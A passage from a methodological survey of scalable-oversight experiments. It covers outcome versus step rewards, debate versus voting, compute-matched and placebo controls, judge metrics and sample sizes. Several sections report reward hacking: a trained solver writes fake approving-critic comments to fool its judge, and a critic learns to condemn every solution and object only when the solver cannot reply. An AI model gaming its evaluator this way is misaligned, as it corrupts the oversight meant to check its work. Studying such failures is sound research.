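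The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues' guarantee depends on $C$, and Emadi points out that $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps in the problems that *The Critical Horizon* studies. Suppose the model that produced the data gets each step right 90% of the time. It writes a flawless 40-step solution in only 1.5% of attempts, since $0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$. A perfect model writes one every time, so $C$ is at least 68. For 100 steps, $C$ is at least 37,000. The theorem still holds for such a model, but it no longer implies that a reasonable amount of data is enough.

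Language models are a difficult case for the theorem. If the situation at each step is the entire text so far, two solutions never share a situation again once they diverge, and $C$ can become very large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as a step. Their guarantee is more useful where different routes lead back to the same situation, as in some robotics problems.

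The results also concern different goals. Jia and colleagues want a policy that earns a high total reward, and Emadi wants to know whether a given step was sound. If later steps nearly always repair an early error, a learner that overlooks the error loses almost no reward but still can't identify the step as wrong. Uesato and colleagues measured this same difference with final-answer error and trace error.

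Coverage also matters when the learner collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a related coverage measure is small. They also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. The exponent is the number of features that determine the reward, so outcomes may not be enough even when solutions are short.

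*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a more moderate estimate. Its theorem predicts that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps. That factor is 6.7 for 20 steps, which matched the result of an experiment, and 21.7 for 100 steps. The reduction depends on the steps not being redundant, and the paper recommends treating outcome feedback as equally efficient when nobody can verify this. For 20-step solutions, half of which are right, a step label carries only 3.2 times as many bits as a right-or-wrong mark, so counting bits may understate how much step labels reduce the number of examples needed.

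### Controlled studies of 2026

If outcomes contain more information than older methods extract, better methods should narrow the gap between outcome and process feedback. *SPRM* (2026) tested this by training the same base model on the same 20,000 solutions with labels from different sources, then measuring how well each resulting model found errors on ProcessBench.

| Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
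| The final outcome, copied to every step | 29.5 |
| Monte Carlo step labels | 34.9 |
| Step labels from a model that read the steps | 57.0 |
| Each step's contribution to the outcome | 58.5 |

The last row uses an idea from cooperative game theory, in which players share a reward according to what each adds to it. These labels come from final outcomes alone, yet they did slightly better than labels from a model that had read every step. This weakens the conclusion that finding errors requires a competent reader. Monte Carlo labels may have done poorly because of how they assign credit to steps.

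The first row is a weak baseline because copying a "wrong" mark to every step trains the reward model to treat the sound steps before the error as wrong too. In the eight-step example, this mislabels an average of 3.5 steps in each wrong solution. The 29-point lead over this baseline is therefore less informative than the narrow lead over the model-written labels.

Outcome feedback can also teach a model to check steps without any step labels, but this depends on the model, so a result from one model may not hold for another. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether whole solutions were right and tracked how well they could find errors. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started out better at checking work step by step, and it improved at both tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whole solutions but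 later got worse at finding the errors in them.

Step rewards can also change how training progresses. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained AI agents to analyse data, using either outcome rewards alone or rewards that included scores for the steps. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's behaviour became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. Adding step scores kept its behaviour more varied and its reward rising, and the agent ended up more accurate. The step scores came from a separate reward model, so the difference may also reflect that model's training. The researchers could test whether step-level detail helped by having the same reward model give each attempt a single overall score.

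## Matching computation, length and training conditions

Two evaluators' judgements can rest on very different amounts of work even when both read the same material. In the forty-line proof example, the critic added no new material but had searched up to forty lines, while the evaluator had time to check only five. An evaluator with time to check all forty would have been right every time without a critic.

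Equal computation is a harder test than equal inputs. An evaluator who only lacks time may gain as much from more time as from a critique. More time won't help an evaluator who can't recognize a false line even when looking at it, but an explanation from a stronger model might. Debate is mainly meant for evaluators who lack that skill, so its supporters need to show that its gains don't come from effort alone.

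### Gains from extra samples and thinking time

Suppose a model judge marks a solution correctly 60% of the time, and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. The majority verdict of nine attempts is then correct 73% of the time, even though the judge has received no new facts or arguments. But if the judge makes the same mistakes on every attempt, its accuracy stays at 60% with voting.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. In *DeepCritic* (2025), a majority vote over eight judgements improved every critique model tested. Longer thinking also helps, at least for critics. Human annotators in *Counsel* (2026) found fewer mistaken or badly reasoned criticisms when a judge model used more reasoning effort. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at marking solutions, so a critic's thinking time could determine whether debate works.

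*RTLC* (2026) shows how easily a critic could get credit for these effects. In its system, a model judge writes ten candidate verdicts under a structured prompt, and a critic then compares them and picks one. The structured prompt and the extra samples together raised accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, and the critic added another 0.9. An experiment that compared only the complete system with a single plain judgement would have credited the whole 14-point gain to critique.

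### Four controls for computation

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal model calls | Allows each method the same number of answers or judgements | A gain from more attempts | The length of each call |
| Equal tokens | Gives the baseline as many tokens as the debate uses | A gain from more reading and writing | Which model uses the tokens, and for what |
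| Equal evaluator time | Gives the judge the same minutes, votes or reasoning budget | A gain from longer deliberation by the judge | The work of the debaters or critic |
| Placebo critique | Shows the judge a critique written for another problem | A gain from longer input, a second look or a general warning | The critic's work on the actual problem |

Matching one resource can leave another unmatched. For example, a debate can use as many calls as its baseline and still use far more tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources a comparison could match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent samples and tool calls. No experiment can match all six, so the experimenter should choose which to match before seeing the results.

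An exact match isn't always necessary. A win counts in debate's favour only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resources, so beating a single quick answer shows very little. If debate doesn't win, a baseline that used no more than debate did is enough to rule out an advantage, so debate clearly fails the test if it loses to a method that used less.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also works out how many independent answers cost as many tokens as a discussion. Suppose $K$ agents speak in each of $T$ rounds, and each reads what the others wrote in the previous round. The equivalent number of answers is

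$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, the rest being the prompt. With three agents, three rounds and $r = 0.5$, the agents make nine calls, but these cost as much as 15 independent answers. The extra six pay for reading the other agents' messages.

### Multi-agent debate and voting

Researchers learned to match computation from a related technique called *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. There is no judge, and no copy has to defend an assigned side. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that the technique improved models' reasoning.

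*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on 1,319 grade-school maths problems and compared the technique with a majority vote over independent answers. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated | Multi-agent debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
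| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Du and colleagues had compared three debating agents with a vote over three answers. On that comparison, debate still led slightly in the new experiment, 83.2% to 82.5%. But three agents that each revise once produce six answers, and a vote over six answers beat the debate. With nine answers on each side, debate was 5 percentage points behind.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that accuracy in the experiments in *Debate or Vote* (2025) averaged 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for debate among five agents and 74.7% for a vote over five answers. The vote used the answers the agents gave before reading one another's, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

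A simple model explains how a discussion can do this. Say that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability 0.3, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability 0.1. Average accuracy then moves towards

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 75\%$$

Agents that start below 75% accuracy improve and agents that start above it get worse, even though each agent is three times as likely to correct a mistake as to make one. The model assumes that these probabilities don't depend on how many other agents are right.

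*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran the comparison on 23 open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers.

| Task | One answer | Multi-agent debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
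| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It tied with the vote on three tasks and lost to it on the fourth. Debate and the vote each generated nine answers and about the same number of output tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents repeatedly reread the discussion. A control vote matched on total tokens could have included about 30 answers.

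Length can also put debate at an unfair disadvantage. Ferreira and colleagues found that some discussions were longer than the models could take in, but no error message had appeared. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points before they corrected this, and the two were level afterwards.

Two other studies had broadly similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single models and groups of models the same number of thinking tokens, and found that the single models matched or beat the groups. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting slightly on average.

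These results don't settle whether debate helps a weak judge, because the agents in them are all trying to answer the question and none is supervising a stronger agent. Voting also requires deciding which answers count as the same, which is easy for numbers but not for essays or research plans. The results do show that a single unaided answer or judgement is too weak a baseline for any method that uses several model calls.

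### Placebo critiques

The experimenter can test whether the content of a critique matters by swapping each critique for one of the same style and length written about another problem. Matching the number of calls and tokens doesn't test this.

In a student project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, Yao (2026) used this control on a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. Yao had the model retry 800 failed attempts under different conditions.

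| What the model received | Puzzles solved on the new attempt |
|---|---|
| Feedback on its own error, such as the value it had reached | 4.8% |
| "The answer is incorrect. Try again." | 4.3% |
| Feedback on a different failed attempt | 3.8% |
| No feedback and no sight of the old attempt | 6.9% |

Real feedback was only one point better than the placebo, and starting over beat both. Without the last two rows, the 4.8% would have looked like successful use of feedback. The model had only half a billion parameters, so it may have been too weak to use the information. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered experiment on small programming models, also found that placebos did about as well as real criticism.

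A larger discussion can fail the same test. In one experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each agent held a different part of the evidence, so discussion could have given agents new information. Debate beat a vote that used less computation, but it did worse than a placebo discussion with mismatched content and worse than random guessing among the four answers.

A placebo doesn't always help as much as the information it replaces. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, a reference answer from another question helped judges much less than the correct reference answer, so most of the benefit came from the content.

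A placebo critique also shows whether critiques make a judge more suspicious of every solution. Suppose 70% of solutions are wrong and the judge approves every solution, for an accuracy of 30%. If each solution then comes with a hostile critique, and any hostile critique makes the judge reject, accuracy rises to 70% even though the judge still can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Hostile placebo critiques would produce the same gain.

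A critique of an obviously different problem may be too easy to dismiss. A stricter placebo would be a critique of another wrong solution to the same problem, so that the topic and vocabulary fit but the error it describes is in the wrong place.

### Choosing solutions with a critic's help

When debate is used to train a solver, improving individual verdicts isn't enough, because the verdicts become rewards and the solver learns whatever earns them. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitates this optimization pressure without training a model. It uses *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N solutions and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Increasing N selects more strongly for whatever the judge favors.

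For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judge and had to say whether the solution was correct. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" as opposed to "no". If the solutions are ranked by score from 1 to $N$, with $N$ the best, then drawing $n$ of them at random (with replacement) and keeping the best selects rank $k$ with probability

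$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the one the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of selection when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. The researchers could therefore calculate the effect of more selection pressure without generating new solutions. They applied the same procedure to the critic, which keeps the critique that lowers the judge's score the most.

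A critic can change which solution best-of-N selects. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so best-of-N selects the wrong one. If critiques lower these scores to 0.4 and 0.7, it selects the right one. The correctness of the selected solution is what matters, even if the judge's scores are poor in other ways.

The experiment used 28 problems from competition programming, visual grid puzzles, and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming but raised it by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on proofs. Choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no reliable difference.

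To test whether the gain came from extra text, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together. This improved the solver on all three kinds of task. Debate kept its lead on programming and grid puzzles but lost it on proofs.

The control was fairly strict, because the solver could now reason before answering, while the debating models had their reasoning turned off to save money. Critics without private reasoning sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. They might have done better with more time to think.

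The loss on proofs also makes sense, because a critic can only help choose among the solutions already written. If all 50 are wrong, the critic can't help, but thinking for longer can still produce a correct proof.

But the control matched the length of one debate, not the computation used for the whole selection. In the condition with an ordinary critic, each solution's score was an average over many critiques, while the baseline judge scored each solution once. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had very little effect except on programming with rebuttals.

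In a further test on programming problems, the researchers gave the judge more computation by letting it reason in writing and sampling it eight times for each transcript. This improved its performance without a critic, but critiques and rebuttals from the stronger model still helped more than the judge's extra reasoning. This is good evidence that the debates did more than give the judge extra time, though the test covered only ten programming problems.

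### Training with and without a critic

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition maths with three kinds of reward. In one-player feedback, a judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the judge also read a critique. The third reward came from a program with an answer key. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve problems and to critique solutions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed.

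Peak accuracy was 72.6% with one-player feedback, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between one-player feedback and the answer key (2.11 of 4.67 points).

Comparing peak accuracy understates the practical difference between the two methods. Under one-player feedback, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The experimenters could find both peaks only because they had an answer key. A developer training on tasks without known answers could easily train past the peak, which would hurt accuracy more under one-player feedback than under debate.

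Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily under one-player feedback but stayed stable much longer under debate.

The transcripts show that, without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. One solution includes a made-up critic who can't find any flaws. Solvers trained with a real critic didn't develop this habit, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

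### Other differences between the training runs

The runs also differed in ways that have nothing to do with the critic's arguments.

| Difference under debate | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The learning rate (the size of each update) was four times lower | Delays learning, but also delays learning to fool the judge |
| Only about half of each batch trained the solver | Has the same two effects |
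| The same model also practised criticism | Could improve its maths or interfere with it |
| Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words | Helps by stopping the critic from overwhelming the judge, but prevents some useful explanations |
| The critic could reason privately at any length | Helps by adding work from a stronger model than the judge |

If the first two differences only shrank the solver's updates, each debate step would change the solver about an eighth as much as a one-player step. Because the results are measured in training steps, the judge could then have stayed reliable for longer partly because the solver trained more slowly. But slower training alone would only delay the peak, and debate's peak was also higher. A lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak as well, and we can't tell whether it did here from the three one-player runs, which were repeats with different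 random seeds. One-player training at debate's learning rate would be an easy and informative control.

The same problem affects an experiment with a weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge's performance declined most with no critic, less with a critique, and least with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and only a critique. This suggests that the debaters' work can replace the judge's. But the share of the batch used to train the solver's solutions also fell across these three setups, from all of it to about half and then about a third, so slower training could have contributed.

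In preliminary runs without the word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. The result therefore applies to debate with limits that the researchers had adjusted until debate worked. They also tried to improve the baseline, one-player feedback, by asking the judge to choose between two solutions and by making the solver write short numbered steps. Both changes did worse than the plain version.

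The judge voted eight times on each solution with and without a critic, but it used more computation under debate because it had a longer text to read. Only one test in the appendices matches the total number of judgements. It compares one-player feedback, using seven votes, with choosing between pairs. The appendices report no control that gives the one-player judge as much extra computation as debate uses.

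More votes alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Averaging reduces random errors in the reward, but a solver that impersonates an approving critic exploits an error the judge makes consistently. A better control would give the one-player judge a longer reasoning budget or a neutral review by the stronger model. The preliminary runs with a fixed critic come closest to the neutral review, and they did no better than one-player feedback, so extra text and computation are less likely to explain the whole gain.

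### A critic that fools the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that used smaller open models and had a less reassuring result. It also trained a solver and a critic on competition maths. With a weak judge, debate made the solver more accurate than one-player feedback, but less accurate than answer-key rewards. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. Each curve came from a single random seed.

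The researchers say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the one-player feedback prompts. This favours debate, and prompts can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues examined a report that a model's score on a constrained writing task rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after it revised its work. The feedback prompt had described the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

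The critic in the concurrent experiment learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the four-turn version, it often agreed with the solver at first and then called the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver nevertheless kept improving. This is possible because training compares different solutions to the same problem, so a correct solution only has to receive a higher reward than an incorrect one. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, and later only 30% and 10%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 48%. The gap between the approval rates for correct and incorrect solutions shrinks from 30 to 20 percentage points, but the solver is still rewarded for being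 right.

The judge's accuracy can therefore fall even if training hasn't failed, or stay stable even if the critic's arguments are unsound. Experimenters should report the solver's accuracy as well as the judge's, and measure separately how often the judge approves correct and incorrect solutions.

### How a match can fail during training

Even if an experimenter matches two methods exactly at the start of training, they may no longer match at the end, because training changes what the models write.

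In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the one-player judge's instructions and number of votes stayed the same, but its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver became more persuasive, in effect leading the judge to do less work. In the debate runs, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, so the judge's information changed there too. When trained debaters argued about hidden stories, they quoted almost twice as much text as untrained ones.

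Strict token limits can keep lengths from diverging, but they don't control the content, and they may restrict one method more than the other. It is better to measure, at several points in training, how much the judge reads, how much it writes, and how much of the text is relevant to the problem.

Late in training, the two judges are marking solutions by different solvers, so the debate judge may do better because critiques help it or because its solver never learned to impersonate an approving critic. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could have the same judge mark solutions from both solvers, each with and without a critique. If critiques help on both sets, they improve judging directly. If the judge does well on the debate-trained solver's solutions even without critiques, the benefit came from training a solver that is easier to judge.

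## Measuring the difference and checking a published result

Two groups of judges can have the same material and time but start with different knowledge. If an experimenter compares only their final scores, that difference will look like an effect of the method. The choice of score can also make the worse method look better, and if the experiment is small, the experimenter may not be able to tell a real difference from chance.

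### What judges already know

One way to account for prior knowledge is to have a separate group of judges answer unaided, so that the judges who read a debate don't have to commit to an answer first. But the groups have to be large, because chance may put more knowledgeable people in one of them.

The alternative is to ask the same people before and after they use the method. This also shows how many judges the method corrected and how many it misled. Being asked twice can itself change people's answers, so the safest design for human judges assigns them to methods at random and includes a group that answers twice without help. The choice of design matters less with AI judges, because a fresh copy has no record of an earlier answer.

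Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement before and after the intervention. They collected 507 judgements across five conditions, on topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In one condition, 92 people read a debate, and in another, 80 people questioned a consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.25%) |
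| Wrong at first, then corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then misled | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.75%) |

The consultancy group started 10 percentage points ahead, so the size of debate's advantage depends on how we calculate it. Debate leads by 9 points in final accuracy. In improvement it leads by 19 points, but that figure flatters debate, because its group had more wrong answers to correct. A fairer estimate applies each method's rates of correcting and misleading people to a group that starts half right:

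$$\text{debate: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{19}{54} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{34}{38} \approx 62\% \qquad \text{consultancy: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{16}{39} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{23}{41} \approx 49\%$$

This gives debate a lead of about 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 27. The lead comes entirely from debate misleading far fewer of the people who were right at first, as we would expect when the consultant has to defend the false statement half the time. Consultancy corrected mistakes slightly more often than debate did.

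Guessing could also have raised the debate group's accuracy, because the group started at 41.3% and people who guess twice on a two-option question will tend to move towards 50%. But if all 23 people who changed their answers after a debate had been guessing, about 14 of the changes would have been corrections. In fact 19 were, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly after debate (p = 0.028) and didn't change significantly after consultancy (p = 1.0). Each test compares a group with its own earlier answers. A significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Showing that requires a test of the difference between them. The 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy between the groups runs from about −6 to 24 points.

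The two groups' conditions also differed. Debate judges read a finished transcript, while consultancy judges had to write questions. Debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour, and consultancy judges earned £11.48.

The AI judges varied much more. Five proprietary models were already right 85% to 93% of the time, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of that fall depended on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Testing only one order could have made debate look either nearly harmless or very harmful to Gemma's accuracy.

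Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, so that some would start out mistaken. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy changed little after debate, from 52.3% to 50.8%. But accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the false one. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have been following instructions rather than revising a belief.

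### Judges grouped by prior belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. These participants judged claims about the disease in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The debaters and consultants could cite reference sources, so both methods gave the judges new information.

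| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

The groups started within a few points of each other, so their final scores are easier to compare than those in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Debate improved both groups by 7 points, although Rahman and colleagues say that its benefits were most pronounced for people with mainstream beliefs. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their scores and raised those of sceptical judges.

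It isn't clear that the two groups differ in this way, because the interaction between belief and method was not significant (p = 0.13).

"Prior belief" also means different things in the two studies. One grouped judges as mainstream or sceptical, and the two groups were about equally accurate at the start. Carro and colleagues grouped people by whether their general belief about the topic was correct. In their debate condition, those with a correct belief started at 61.7% accuracy and the others at 20%, so only this second grouping separates judges by what they knew.

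### Choosing a score

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It combines two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that the judge rejects.

Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient combine the same four counts in other ways. Let $TP$ be the number of right answers accepted, $TN$ wrong answers rejected, $FP$ wrong answers accepted and $FN$ right answers rejected. Macro-F1 averages a score for recognizing right answers and a score for recognizing wrong ones:

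$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac12\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

The Matthews correlation equals

$$(a - f)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{s(1-s)}}$$

where $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is the false acceptance rate, $q$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $s$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts.

According to *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020), MCC is high only when a classifier does well on all four confusion matrix categories (true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives).

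Suppose one judge accepts every answer, while another checks the work and accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers in the set | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Macro-F1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 90 of 100 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 | Undefined |
| Checks the work | 90 of 100 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
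| Always agrees | 50 of 100 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | Undefined |
| Checks the work | 50 of 100 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

When 90% of the answers are right, the judge who always agrees has the higher accuracy despite never catching a mistake. Macro-F1 gives a more sensible ranking, with the other judge higher. The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient divides by zero for a judge who never rejects anything, and software often reports the result as 0.

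Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation can change with the share of right answers even when the judge's behavior stays the same. The judge who checks the work behaves identically in both sets, but its macro-F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.66 when right answers become more common. These scores are therefore hard to compare across experiments with different shares of right answers, or between early and late training if the model's accuracy has changed.

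Real AI judges can come close to always agreeing. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on students' Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be about 91% accurate, while one that accepted everything would be about 92.5% accurate.

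Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This average doesn't depend on how many answers are right. The judge who always agrees scores 50%, and the one who checks the work scores 80%. They also show how a judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two AI systems:

$$\text{measured difference} = (\text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{false acceptance rate}) \times \text{true difference}$$

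If one system is truly 10 points more accurate than another, the judge who checks the work will find a difference of $(0.8 - 0.2) \times 10 = 6$ points, and the judge who always agrees will find no difference.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports separately whether a method makes judges better at spotting errors and whether it makes them more willing to reject, because a single number can't distinguish the two effects. It also records whether an evaluator that rejects faulty work names the actual fault, since a very suspicious evaluator will reject a lot of faulty work without finding the fault. If a paper publishes both error rates (how often judges accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones), readers can work out the accuracy for whatever share of right answers they expect.

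### How many judgements an experiment needs

Experimenters usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two separate groups with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent judgements needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80%. Telling 75% from 70% takes about 1,250 judgements per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

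Detecting an interaction in a crossed design takes more judgements, because all four cells add noise. An interaction of 5 points takes about 2,500 judgements in each cell, or 10,000 in all. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate's lead was 10.5 points larger among mainstream judges than among sceptical ones. Detecting an interaction of that size would take about 640 independent sessions per cell, and they had between 216 and 232.

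Using the same questions for both methods can reduce these numbers a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. If $d$ is the share of questions that a judge gets right under one method only, and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy, the experimenter needs about

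$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

questions. Suppose 10% of questions are answered correctly only with debate and 5% only without it. Then $d$ is 0.15, and detecting the 5-point difference takes about 460 questions instead of 1,250 per group. The saving is largest with AI judges, because the same judge can answer each question under both methods. With people, two different judges usually have to take the same question, so pairing removes only the noise that comes from the question itself.

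All these figures assume that judgements are independent, and many aren't. In Miller's example, a reading test had 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages made the margin of error about three times larger, so the test was only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. The same problem arises when each person judges several cases, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

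Repeated votes from one AI judge add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of copies of small Qwen models. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes carry about as much information as one independent vote.

In a comparison of training methods, the training run is also a unit. A thousand test questions can measure one trained model precisely, but they can't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

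Small experiments often find no significant difference between two methods, which is weak evidence that the methods are equal. If the true accuracies are 75% and 70% and each group makes 100 judgements, the experiment will miss the difference about 88% of the time. Even an exact tie would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 12 points in either direction.

To show that two methods are nearly equal, researchers must choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. Showing that two methods are within 5 points of each other takes about 1,370 judgements per group if they are truly equal.

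### Questions to ask about a published comparison

The order of these questions matters, because good statistics can't rescue a comparison that tests the wrong claim.

1. **What is the claim?** It may be that the whole method works better, that its particular mechanism helps, or that extra information helps.
2. **What could the evaluator draw on under each method?** An inventory answers this. If a program computed the reward, the inventory should include everything the program could read.
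3. **Could a simpler method have used the same information or computation?** For a debate with quotations, the comparison might be the quotations alone. For a method with many model calls, it might be a vote.
4. **Who decided which answers were right?** If a model marked them, its errors can distort the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge with a 30% false acceptance rate and a 10% false rejection rate. It overrates any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any system above that. Close agreement with human markers doesn't remove the risk, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found.
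5. **Where did each group start?** Look for accuracy before the method was used, and for differences in how the researchers recruited, paid or instructed the groups.
6. **What does the score hide?** Look for both error rates and the share of answers that were right.
7. **How uncertain is the difference itself?** Count independent people, questions and training runs, and look for an interval around the difference.

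### A worked example: step rewards on GSM8K

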